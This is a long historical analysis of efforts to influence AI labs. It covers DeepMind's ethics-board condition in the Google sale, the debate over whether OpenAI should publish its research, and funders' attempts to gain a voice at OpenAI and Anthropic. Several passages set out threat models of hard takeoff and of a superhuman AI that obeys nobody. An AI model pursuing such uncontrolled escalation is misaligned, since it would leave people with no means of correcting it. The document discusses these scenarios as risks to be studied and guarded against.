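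Talks about independence went on in some form until 2021. By then the founders' ideas included the kind of legal structure non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the negotiations were over, and that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*, a podcast episode about the report, reports that Google ended the talks.

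The Verge identified the new reviewer as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council and noted that the Journal had not mentioned what became of the 2014 board. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy" along with Alphabet's full support. That may have been true of its daily research, but it left open the question the founders had raised in 2014, which was who would decide about AGI if DeepMind and Google disagreed.

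### Why the founders could ask for more before the sale

Before January 2014, DeepMind's founders owned a company that Google wanted and could sell it to someone else. Google might have lost the deal by refusing their conditions, each of which would only slightly limit what it could do in an uncertain future. A promise about AGI would have seemed especially easy to make, because few people in business expected anyone to build it soon.

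After the sale, Google owned DeepMind's shares and research, and DeepMind depended on Google for money. In 2017 DeepMind charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million. The founders also had a personal reason to stay, because they would receive part of their payment for the company only if they remained for a set period. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed the date back by two years. Hodson thought Hassabis's shares were probably worth around £100 million.

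They still had some power. Many researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and might have followed him out, and Google would rather have them work for it at a distance than lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also brought Google good publicity, especially in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. These advantages could protect the laboratory's day-to-day freedom, because Google gained from leaving it alone, but they were much less useful for getting control of AGI, which Google would be giving up permanently.

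The $5 billion in pledges was an attempt to regain the bargaining power the founders had in 2014, when they could credibly go elsewhere. The money would have covered DeepMind's losses for more than ten years at the 2017 rate, but the company's costs then rose steeply. British company filings later showed that it had used more than $9.6 billion of Google's money for operating expenses. A new company would have needed to raise far more than the pledged amount and would have started without the computers, code and patents that belonged to Google, so Google could refuse the founders' terms with little fear that they would leave.

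No one outside Google could enforce the condition, either. Thiel and the other early investors had sold their shares, at a return of about 5,000% by Hodson's figures. The founders, who were supposed to hold Google to its word, had become its employees. Both sides kept the terms secret, so outside campaigners could not show that Google had broken them. No regulator had a role in the agreement. This weakness would have been easier to fix in 2013 than later. The founders could have asked for a published contract, a deadline for the board to start work, or a penalty for missing it.

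### What became of the conditions

In April 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT alarmed Google, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, announced a new Scientific Board to oversee the progress and direction of its research. The board the founders had demanded had a different purpose, which was to protect the public from misuse by Google or anyone else. From then on, the founders' influence over how Google used AI depended mainly on Hassabis's job as head of the unit.

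In 2025 Google changed its public pledge on weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, criticised the company for "reversing its stance on military AI applications" (quoted in Turner 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*). The pledge was a separate, company-wide policy, so changing it did not in itself breach the terms of the sale. In 2026 Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon that, by Turner's account, placed no restrictions on the use of its AI for autonomous weapons. This agreement is very hard to reconcile with the 2014 ban if the ban covered the models that DeepMind's successor now builds.

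On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he would become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to lead Alphabet's drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, formerly the chief technology officer, took over day-to-day control and reports directly to Pichai, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). Kavukcuoglu did not receive the title of chief executive. Sen (2026) wrote in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* that employees saw the new structure as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California.

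The reasons for the restructuring were probably commercial. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) connected it with delayed models and several prominent departures, and Google was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. No evidence suggests that Google moved Hassabis to escape a promise about safety. As chairman, he can still have influence, and he remains close to Pichai's level in the wider company. But the original arrangement relied on the founders being there to insist on it, and Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory, while Suleyman left years ago.

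One part of the 2014 deal could in theory still apply. If Hodson's source was right, the board gains control over AGI only when DeepMind creates it, and nobody at Google has announced that DeepMind has done so. But there are reasons to doubt that the agreement still stands. Nobody has named the board's members in the past ten years, and Hassabis did not mention the agreement when he told staff in 2021 that Google executives would review their work.

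### How strong the case is

The founders' contact with Google clearly came before the decision. They negotiated through much of 2013, and the agreement that closed the sale included the promise of a board. This order of events is rarely so easy to establish, because in most cases of influence the advocate has no formal part in the decision.

Google's acceptance of the demand also shows that the demand influenced it, but not why. The founders may have convinced Google that the danger was real, or Google may have only wanted the company and thought the condition would be easy to meet. Its conduct after the sale fits the second explanation better. It let the board lapse, refused to give independent members the deciding votes, and finally put its own executives in charge of review. Page may have sincerely shared some of the founders' concerns, but he is not known to have written so at the time.

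Without the founders' demand, Google would almost certainly have bought DeepMind without an ethics board. No law required one, and Google did not want one for publicity, since it left the board out of its announcement and never named the members. Facebook's rival bid helps to explain why Google gave in, but competition alone would have pushed Google towards a higher price, not an ethics board. The arrangement was also very unusual. Bostrom told The Guardian that he could not think of another case in which a small group had sold itself to a large company and set up a mechanism to make the buyer use its inventions ethically and safely.

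The founders may have wanted the board partly to protect DeepMind's independence. Hassabis had tried to do so from the start, and a board that included all three founders and had power over the company's most valuable technology would have served that purpose very well. People who know him say he thought that only a DeepMind free of Google's profit motive could develop AI responsibly, and that he believed he was the scientist best placed to do so. On that view, safety and autonomy are nearly the same thing. Around 2019, an OpenAI executive proposed over dinner that if either lab came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should then work together, so that neither would cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to go on alone. This suggests that he put autonomy first when the two conflicted, but only weakly, because he had good reasons to distrust OpenAI by then.

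The decision did not last in any publicly visible form. The ethics board is known to have met once in the year and a half after the sale, and by 2021 Google's executives had taken over the review of DeepMind's work. In practice, the founders gained several years of unusual freedom to do research in London, which they might have had without the board.

People outside DeepMind had little traceable influence on the safety condition. Tallinn had invested and shared the founders' fears, but he did not take part in the negotiations. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out later in 2014, too late to have prompted the condition, though his earlier papers might have contributed. Musk and Hoffman could have influenced DeepMind at the SpaceX meeting, but the meeting produced nothing. The most likely outside influence came earlier, when the founders were looking for money among people who already took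 AGI seriously, some of whom had argued for years that it could be dangerous. Hassabis first presented DeepMind to the public in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference about machines that become more intelligent than people, where he hoped to meet Thiel. By 2013 the founders did not need an advocate to tell them to ask for safeguards, but it is no longer possible to say how much of that conviction came from the people they met while raising money.

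## How a forwarded argument bore on OpenAI's retreat from openness

OpenAI's founders set up the laboratory largely because Google, after buying DeepMind, owned the lab that seemed closest to AGI. When Altman proposed the new laboratory to Musk, he wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The founders launched OpenAI that December and promised to share its work widely. Three weeks later Hassabis sent Musk an essay arguing that this was dangerous. Within an hour Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. OpenAI did become much less open, but the emails alone do not show that Hassabis or the essay was the reason.

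### What OpenAI promised

In its launch announcement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) said that AI should extend "individual human wills" and reach people as broadly and evenly as possible. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

When OpenAI launched, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected its work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and that anything it developed would be available to everyone and not only to Google. Levy asked whether this would also help a "Dr. Evil". Musk replied that the founders had debated the question quite a bit. Altman thought that many AIs controlled by many people would keep the occasional bad actor in check, but that nothing could check a single AI far more powerful than everything else.

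Altman's promise to make everything available was firmer than the one in the announcement, which encouraged publication but still allowed OpenAI to hold back a dangerous result.

### The argument against publishing everything

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist writing under a pen name, published a reply on his blog Slate Star Codex six days after the launch. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) argued that Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about. Alexander thought it would be better than we have a right to expect if anybody at all could control the first superhuman AI. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral will win a fair race because he skips the testing, so Dr. Good needs a head start, which he gives away if he publishes his findings.

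The argument has four premises:

1. AI may go through a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from roughly human-level ability or below to far beyond it.
2. A safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and takes longer.
3. At least one capable builder will skip the safety work.
4. Publication gives that builder whatever the careful builders have discovered.

If all four are true, the least careful builder sets the pace for everyone, and nobody has time to correct the result.

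Alexander's evidence for a hard takeoff comes mostly from evolution. By his rough figures, it took 20 million years to get from cows with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more years to get to nuclear weapons. He also suggested that human intelligence is limited by things like the size of the birth canal. Software has no such limit, so researchers who understood how a cow's mind works might reach human level and beyond by adding hardware. The analogy is suggestive at best, because most human progress since spears came from people accumulating knowledge, which takes time. AI has also improved over years since 2015, through many intermediate models, rather than going from cow to genius in a month, as in Alexander's illustration. A sudden jump could still come later, for instance if AI systems took over most AI research.

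Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander on this point by stressing how much computing the first human-level AI would need. He wanted open source AI and strong public opposition to large secret projects. If only a few organisations can afford the hardware, a careless amateur could do little with a published design, though a careless corporation could still use it.

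The claim that safe AI is harder to build has held up better. Alexander's example was Google Maps, which occasionally gave directions that led off a cliff even after years of work by excellent engineers. Google can patch its maps, but a sufficiently capable AI might resist a patch. Testing any system also takes time. But safety and usefulness overlap, because customers want a system that does what they ask. Even Dr. Amoral therefore has a commercial reason to do some safety work, and he could copy Dr. Good's safety methods if they were public.

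Whether somebody will skip the work depends heavily on how many builders there are. Suppose that each of N builders has an independent probability c of going ahead without adequate safeguards. The probability that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − c)^N

If c is 0.1, the result is 27% for three builders and 88% for 20. These numbers are invented, and real companies watch one another instead of deciding independently. But the example shows why Alexander thought the most careless person would determine the outcome, since the restraint of the others makes little difference in a large enough group.

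The premise about publication was the weakest one in 2015. OpenAI had only just started, and researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already presenting their latest work at conferences, so OpenAI's papers would have added little to what Dr. Amoral could read. The premise becomes stronger as a lab moves ahead of the others, and stronger still if the lab publishes working code or trained models instead of ideas. A later critique, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, objected that OpenAI was by then a credible competitor to DeepMind and that its published results helped others become competitors too, some of whom might care less about safety.

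Alexander's argument is therefore a better case for closing later than for closing in 2015. He seems to have allowed for this, since he ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

### The reply from concentration of power

OpenAI's founders could answer that secrecy is also dangerous because it makes it more likely that a few people will control advanced AI. Alexander considered three cases. He argued that if AI improves slowly, governments will have time to break up or regulate a company that becomes too powerful, as the American government threatened to do with Microsoft. If AI improves very fast and still obeys its owner, a malicious owner like Dr. Evil is a real threat, and OpenAI should not be giving him its research. If it improves very fast and obeys nobody, it hardly matters who owns it. He did not think openness was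 worth an added risk of extinction in any of these cases.

In answering the slow case, Alexander assumes that governments are willing and able to act. But a company could gain enormous influence over ten years while the government was its customer. Alexander was also surprisingly unworried that Google might secretly build something stronger than the American state. He wrote that he would prefer constitutional government, but he did not think a world run by Google was comparable to the destruction of humanity. Musk had helped found OpenAI to prevent a world run by Google, so this part of the argument was unlikely to persuade him.

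People who worked on AI safety were divided over openness. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a different defence of openness from Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher. He considered proprietary systems that control what everyone reads and sees more dangerous in the short term than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open source AI. This does not address Alexander's worry about AI that no user controls.

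### Bostrom's analysis

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* gave the fullest treatment of the question slightly later. It separated the control problem (how to make AI do what its designers intend) from the political problem (how to make sure that those who control AI use it for the common good). The paper appeared in a journal in 2017, but a version was circulating by 4 May 2016, when O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) recommended it.

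Bostrom largely agreed with Alexander on the control problem, but his argument did not depend on a hard takeoff. He argued that openness would make the race closer. Suppose a team needs six more months to add and test safeguards after the rest of its AI is working. A team with a long lead can wait, but in a close race, waiting would let a less careful team take the lead. The same applies if safeguards make an AI slower or less capable. He also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, because all of them might have the same flaw if different labs built them from the same published code.

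On the political problem he thought openness would make it less likely that one developer could monopolise the benefits of AI. It could also help small groups win, and he illustrated this with a model that he admitted was too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building an AI takes k key ideas, and that each idea occurs to a researcher at a rate of r per year. Over y years, a lone researcher has any given idea with probability p, and a group of n researchers who share their work has it with probability q:

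p = 1 − e^(−ry)

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

The group is (q/p)^k times as likely as the loner to find all k ideas. If ry = 0.1 and the group has ten members, for example, q/p is about 6.6. If the AI needs five ideas and everyone works in secret, the group is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed. If everyone has published the first four ideas, the group is only about 6.6 times as likely to find the last one.

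OpenAI's founders could welcome that result, because the large group they feared was Google. But by the same reasoning, publishing also improves the chances of a small, reckless team. The reasoning also assumes that ideas are scarcer than computing power. If computing power is scarcer, publishing ideas shifts the advantage to whoever can buy the most computers, which in 2016 would have included Google.

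Bostrom also considered whether a lab could start open and close later. This would probably do little harm to safety, because early results would likely have spread anyway by the time they mattered. But a lab that can close whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share advanced AI, and such a promise was one of the main reasons for being open.

### Four emails in an hour

On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk about the interviews in which Musk, Altman and others had been praising open source AI. He wrote that openness was not a "panacea" for the safety problem, and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay, which he was sure Musk had already seen, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

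Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever summarised the essay's argument without disputing it, adding that the unscrupulous builder would need an overwhelming amount of hardware. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy for recruitment in the short term, and possibly the medium term. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

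The thread appears in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reproduces documents from public records. The emails' time stamps are in different time zones. Hassabis wrote at 10:12 a.m. US Central time (16:12 UTC). Musk's forwarding message is stamped 8:18 with no time zone, which fits only Pacific time (16:18 UTC), since he could not forward the email before he received it. Sutskever's stamp of 11:06 must be Central time (17:06 UTC), because Musk's answer is marked 17:11 UTC. Sutskever replied 48 minutes after Musk forwarded the email, and the whole exchange took 59 minutes. The published thread contains no reply to Hassabis.

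OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in March 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, but hid the name of the person who had started it. It offered Sutskever's words and Musk's "Yup" as evidence that Musk had never understood the mission to require open-sourcing AGI. In the main text of the post, the quotation from Sutskever stops just before his remark about recruitment. Readers learned that Hassabis had started the exchange two years later, from the 2026 court record of *Musk v. Altman*.

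Hassabis ran OpenAI's main rival. He was already angry with Musk over the SpaceX meeting, and on the day of the launch Altman had told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff. Openness helped OpenAI recruit, so Hassabis stood to gain if it became less open. But DeepMind could read everything OpenAI published, and would lose that access if OpenAI took his advice. His warning also fitted his old hope for a single careful project, so he probably meant what he wrote. Bostrom thanked Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman for comments on the openness paper, which suggests that DeepMind's founders were interested in the question beyond this one email.

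### What OpenAI did afterwards

The founders soon began to describe openness as temporary. In March 2016 a fact-checker for the magazine Wired sent Brockman questions, and he showed Musk his draft answers before replying. He proposed to say that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk replied that this sounded good.

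OpenAI made this official policy in April 2018 with its Charter, a statement of its principles. It wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This policy is close to what Sutskever had written 27 months earlier, though it omitted his point about recruitment. It is also close to Bostrom's view that labs should share safety techniques even when they keep other work to themselves.

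OpenAI credited the Charter partly to feedback from many unnamed people inside and outside the organisation, which is only slight evidence that the forwarded argument influenced it. Paul Christiano, whom Bostrom had also thanked for comments, was working at OpenAI by then, so the argument had at least one other route into the company.

OpenAI's next step away from openness was to hold back the full GPT-2 in February 2019. It had gone much further by March 2023, when it released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, training data and training method, so other researchers could not reproduce the model.

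OpenAI partly reversed course in August 2025 by releasing two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. It kept its most capable models closed. In 2016, its founders had not settled what to release openly, and the industry still has not. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly.

Despite his earlier "Yup", Musk complained on Twitter in February 2023 that OpenAI had been created as an open source non-profit to counterbalance Google, but had become a closed, profit-maximising company that Microsoft effectively controlled, as Fortune (2023) reported. He may have objected to the profits and to Microsoft more than to the secrecy, since he could consistently accept a non-profit keeping dangerous research private and still object to a company doing so for money.

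### Other reasons to close

Recruiting is one rival explanation, and it appears in Sutskever's own email. OpenAI was competing for a few dozen researchers against companies that could pay far more. In February 2016 its founding researchers earned $275,000 a year plus some stock, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a lab that pays less can attract them by letting them publish. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. If openness was largely a recruiting tool, OpenAI would have needed it less as it became famous and better funded, whatever anyone thought about hard takeoffs.

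The need for capital fits the timing of the Charter well. By OpenAI's account, its leaders realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors. In late 2017 the founders decided to create a for-profit company, and the Charter followed a few months later. Investors who expect a return are unlikely to want a company to give its main product away. But the need for capital cannot explain the emails of January 2016, which were written a year before OpenAI's leaders realised how much money they would need.

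The best evidence about why OpenAI later closed its models is Sutskever's own answer to an interviewer at Stanford in April 2023, who asked whether the reason was safety or business necessity. Sutskever said that current models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason, and that the matter was for now "in the competitive phase", though he expected safety to become the obvious reason later (Stanford eCorner, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023). Since safety would have been the more flattering explanation for OpenAI, his answer is strong evidence that competition mattered more at that point.

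His example of a model too dangerous to release had also changed, to an AI that could set up a biological research lab by itself when told to. This is Levy's Dr. Evil scenario, in which an AI obeys the wrong person, whereas Alexander had worried about an AI that obeys nobody. The change makes it harder to trace OpenAI's later secrecy to the essay, because the company's chief scientist was by then using the argument that Alexander had set aside.

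OpenAI's leaders could also use openness against competitors. Willison (2026) reproduces an email from the same lawsuit, which Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. He proposed releasing a language model that was about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do it soon, before the rival company Stability or someone else did. He wrote that a release would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

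Discouraging other open releases could have a safety purpose, and a model of GPT-3's level was well behind the frontier by late 2022, so releasing it would have been consistent with the Charter. But making it harder for new companies to raise money is a commercial aim, and the quoted passage does not mention safety. Altman seems to have judged openness partly by how it would affect OpenAI's rivals, which makes it harder to believe that worry about careless builders determined what OpenAI kept closed.

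### Whether the argument changed anyone's mind

Altman and Musk had thought about withholding dangerous work well before Hassabis wrote on 2 January. In June 2015 Altman emailed Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed with the whole plan. In a November email, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He sent both emails before Alexander wrote the essay. Within a couple of weeks of the launch, and also before Hassabis wrote, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher, told an interviewer that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything, and that in this sense its name was a misnomer.

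Sutskever's reply also looks more like an opinion he already held than a new one. Within 48 minutes he gave a finished position, including an interpretation of the company's name and a view on how long openness would remain useful. He showed no sign that the essay had just changed his mind, like the concession or question about OpenAI's earlier promises that we might expect if it had. This is only moderate evidence, because people do not always say when they have changed their minds, and he might have read the essay when it came out two weeks earlier.

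Musk's main concern probably remained that one company or person would control AI. In February 2016 he told Brockman that a victory for DeepMind would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In April he wrote that OpenAI existed to keep the power of AI from falling into the hands of any one company or person. He could accept that OpenAI might keep some research private without fearing a monopoly any less.

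Even if the argument made a difference, Hassabis may have made little. Musk had another likely way of coming across Alexander's essay, because the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, reposted it on its website. Musk was the institute's principal funder, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*. OpenAI's founders were also familiar with the ideas behind the essay. Alexander counted Musk and Altman among those who had read Bostrom and were deeply concerned about AI risk. Bostrom's book may well have influenced OpenAI's thinking more than the forwarded essay did, but no email connects the book to a particular decision.

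Still, Hassabis's email plausibly led the founders to put a half-formed view into words sooner than they otherwise would have. Altman's proposed bylaw dealt with dangerous technologies one at a time, while Sutskever expected OpenAI to share less in general as it approached AGI, and gave a reason. Musk agreed in writing after Sutskever's email, with Altman and Brockman copied in. Brockman proposed a similar answer to Wired less than three months later, and the Charter followed in 2018.

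OpenAI would probably have stopped publishing everything even if Hassabis had not written. It would have needed the same billions of dollars and faced the same competitors, and its founders had already planned for exceptions to openness. Any lasting influence was more likely on the Charter's explanation that safety concerns would reduce publishing than on how much OpenAI withheld.

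## Investments and grants made to gain a voice

Open Philanthropy also disagreed with how OpenAI talked about openness at its launch. It thought that spreading AI widely might reduce the risks, but that labs might instead need to keep some breakthroughs secure. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined the board. Jaan Tallinn had already been buying stakes in AI companies for years. Both hoped that money would let them speak to a lab's leaders before those leaders made decisions.

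### What a funder gets

Shares in a start-up usually come with votes and regular information about the company's finances and plans. A larger investor may negotiate a seat on the board, or an observer seat, whose holder can attend and speak but not vote. Some contracts let investors veto particular steps, such as a sale of the company. A donor to a non-profit gets no shares, so any formal power has to come from the terms of the grant. Investors and donors can both threaten to withhold further funding, but the threat only works while the organisation needs their money.

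One vote on a board rarely settles anything. Suppose that a seven-member board decides by majority, and that each of the other six members independently backs the chief executive with probability 0.8. The seventh vote matters only if those six split three against three, and the probability of that is:

20 × 0.8³ × 0.2³ ≈ 0.08

With these invented numbers, the vote makes no difference 92% of the time. Directors who have more influence than that get it by seeing plans early and raising objections while colleagues are still undecided. These conversations leave few documents, so outsiders can more easily confirm that a funder had access than that the access changed a decision.

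### Tallinn at DeepMind

Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's writings near the end of his career at Skype and met him in 2009. He then began investing in companies doing fundamental AI research. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution*, a 2023 podcast interview, he said he wanted some influence over what happened inside these companies and was not investing to make money. He introduced himself to Hassabis at a conference. His fund joined DeepMind's second and third investment rounds and, by his account, ended up with about 1% of the company. He eventually became a director.

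Jaan Tallinn told founders that he was investing his own money and had no boss, so he would not push them to take, for example, a defence contract they felt uneasy about. A venture capital fund has to answer to the people whose money it manages. He told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, 2023). Displacing such money could work even if he never persuaded anyone, but its success would be almost impossible to detect because it would consist of greedier investors not being there to make demands.

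In his interviews, Tallinn does not connect his stake to any particular decision at DeepMind. The obvious candidate is the decision to include an ethics board in the sale to Google, but he has said that he did not know the details of those negotiations, although he had been a director. The sale ended whatever voice his shares had given him.

### Tallinn at Anthropic

Tallinn met regularly with Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and offered to pay for safety research there, but he never put money into OpenAI. He evidently did not need to be an investor to get meetings. When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he contacted Amodei immediately. In 2021, Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million.

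Tallinn chose not to take a board seat. In April 2026 he said on the podcast Manifold that he had seen a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. He wanted a director who shared his worries, so he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board. Of the decisions on record, this one comes closest to something Tallinn requested as an investor and got.

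Even so, Anthropic might have chosen Muehlhauser without him. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in the same round, and Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to Anthropic's founders. Muehlhauser later resigned, citing a conflict between the seat and Open Philanthropy's advocacy on AI policy. Tallinn had turned down the seat for much the same reason. Directors owe loyalty to the company, but advocates may want to campaign for laws it opposes, so the people most likely to object to the company's decisions may find it hard to stay on its board.

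Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. In the 2026 podcast, the host, physicist Steve Hsu, asked whether he had helped persuade Anthropic to delay the release of Mythos, a much more capable model. Tallinn said he had not done so directly, because each stakeholder had less and less voice as the company grew and events were moving too fast to follow from out of town. This answer is more credible than a claim of success would have been, because investors like to be thought influential.

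Tallinn has also described a clear failure. In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Anthropic and the other labs Tallinn had funded did not sign. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor, complaining of a mismatch between private concern and public avoidance of any step that would address it. Anthropic's policy would explain its refusal no matter who had asked, so the refusal is little evidence of how the company treats private advice. But the labs knew what Tallinn wanted, and they did not do it even though he had funded them.

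He does not seem to have pressed the point in person. When Hsu asked in a 2024 Manifold interview whether he went to Anthropic's headquarters and told Amodei to stop, he said he did not try because it would not work. An investor who asks only for what a company might grant will have little effect on its largest decisions, even if the company rarely refuses.

In the same interview, Tallinn said that he was always a small investor because he did not want to speed the labs up. This is hard to reconcile with his leading a $124 million round. At the time of the launch, Clifford wrote in the newsletter *Thoughts in Between* that it had almost become conventional wisdom that start-ups could not compete directly with DeepMind and OpenAI. Tallinn had mixed feelings, since a safety-focused lab would still be another competitor in the race.

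He argues in his defence that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks Anthropic would have raised as much from venture capitalists without him, perhaps on better terms, but that its founders preferred investors who would not push for profit. If he is right, his investment did little to speed up AI, but Anthropic could also ignore him because it could easily have found another investor. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic, which shows how little control the founders had to give up to raise money.

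### Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was worth $30 million over three years. Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that this was more than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Later in 2017, Yudkowsky's institute received one-eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017).

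Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that the funder expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the research it would fund. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research, close analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups such as Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

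Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It also argued that because planning ten years ahead was so hard, being close to an important lab and able to react was worth more than backing any one line of research. Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but this does not show that the board seat did any good.

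The same page disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic with her brother. Open Philanthropy's view that OpenAI was one of the two leading labs rested largely on its technical advisers' opinions, and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Publishing these ties let readers discount the judgement, but the judgement was still not independent. The ties also make it harder to say what the grant added, since Karnofsky could already talk about OpenAI with two of its researchers at home, though the seat did give him a vote and give the leadership a formal reason to listen to him.

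OpenAI does not seem to have given up much in return. It first approached Open Philanthropy for safety research money, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger grant. In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter writing as one of the funders recalled Altman extending a friendly invitation that they were free to decline. If that is accurate, Altman expected a congenial director and did not see the seat as a concession.

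### Whether the seat changed a decision

Karnofsky's access came before several important decisions. OpenAI published its Charter 13 months after the grant, and it held back GPT-2 and created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The grant cannot explain the earlier change of mind about openness, because Sutskever had set out the new position in January 2016. Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that OpenAI's more recent writing was already closer to its own view.

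The Charter is the best candidate because it deals with safety and governance, which were Karnofsky's responsibility on the board. But OpenAI credited it to feedback from many unnamed people, and a director would normally be involved in such a document whether or not he changed it.

The public record shows that Karnofsky had access, but it does not link any decision to the seat. The commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, but said only that he had made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter added that influence on a board is hard to establish. Another participant remembered hearing from an Open Philanthropy researcher that the seat had led to positive changes, which she could not describe because of a confidentiality agreement. This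 is a second-hand memory of a claim by the funder's own employee, so it deserves little weight. But if the agreement exists, the lack of public examples is weaker evidence that nothing changed.

Open Philanthropy had planned to ask in its review of the grant whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in OpenAI's activities "and/or changes in our thinking". The grant could meet the second criterion without affecting OpenAI. Karnofsky may well have learned things on the board that helped him when he later worked on scaling policies and then joined Anthropic, but any such benefit went to other companies.

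The arrangement was also temporary. Karnofsky later said the seat was for a few years, at a crucial early time for OpenAI's governance, and he left before the board dismissed Altman in 2023. Open Philanthropy would soon have lost its financial leverage anyway, because OpenAI had little reason to fear losing $10 million a year after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in 2019.

### What the labs got in return

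Hoffman argued that OpenAI gained more from the endorsement than from the money. He reasoned that the grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have wanted Open Philanthropy's public support for it as a safety project. OpenAI's later figures cast doubt on his premise about the grant's size. If the roughly $135 million that the non-profit raised includes the grant, Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of it. The endorsement could still have been valuable, especially for recruiting people who worried about AI and might otherwise have stayed away.

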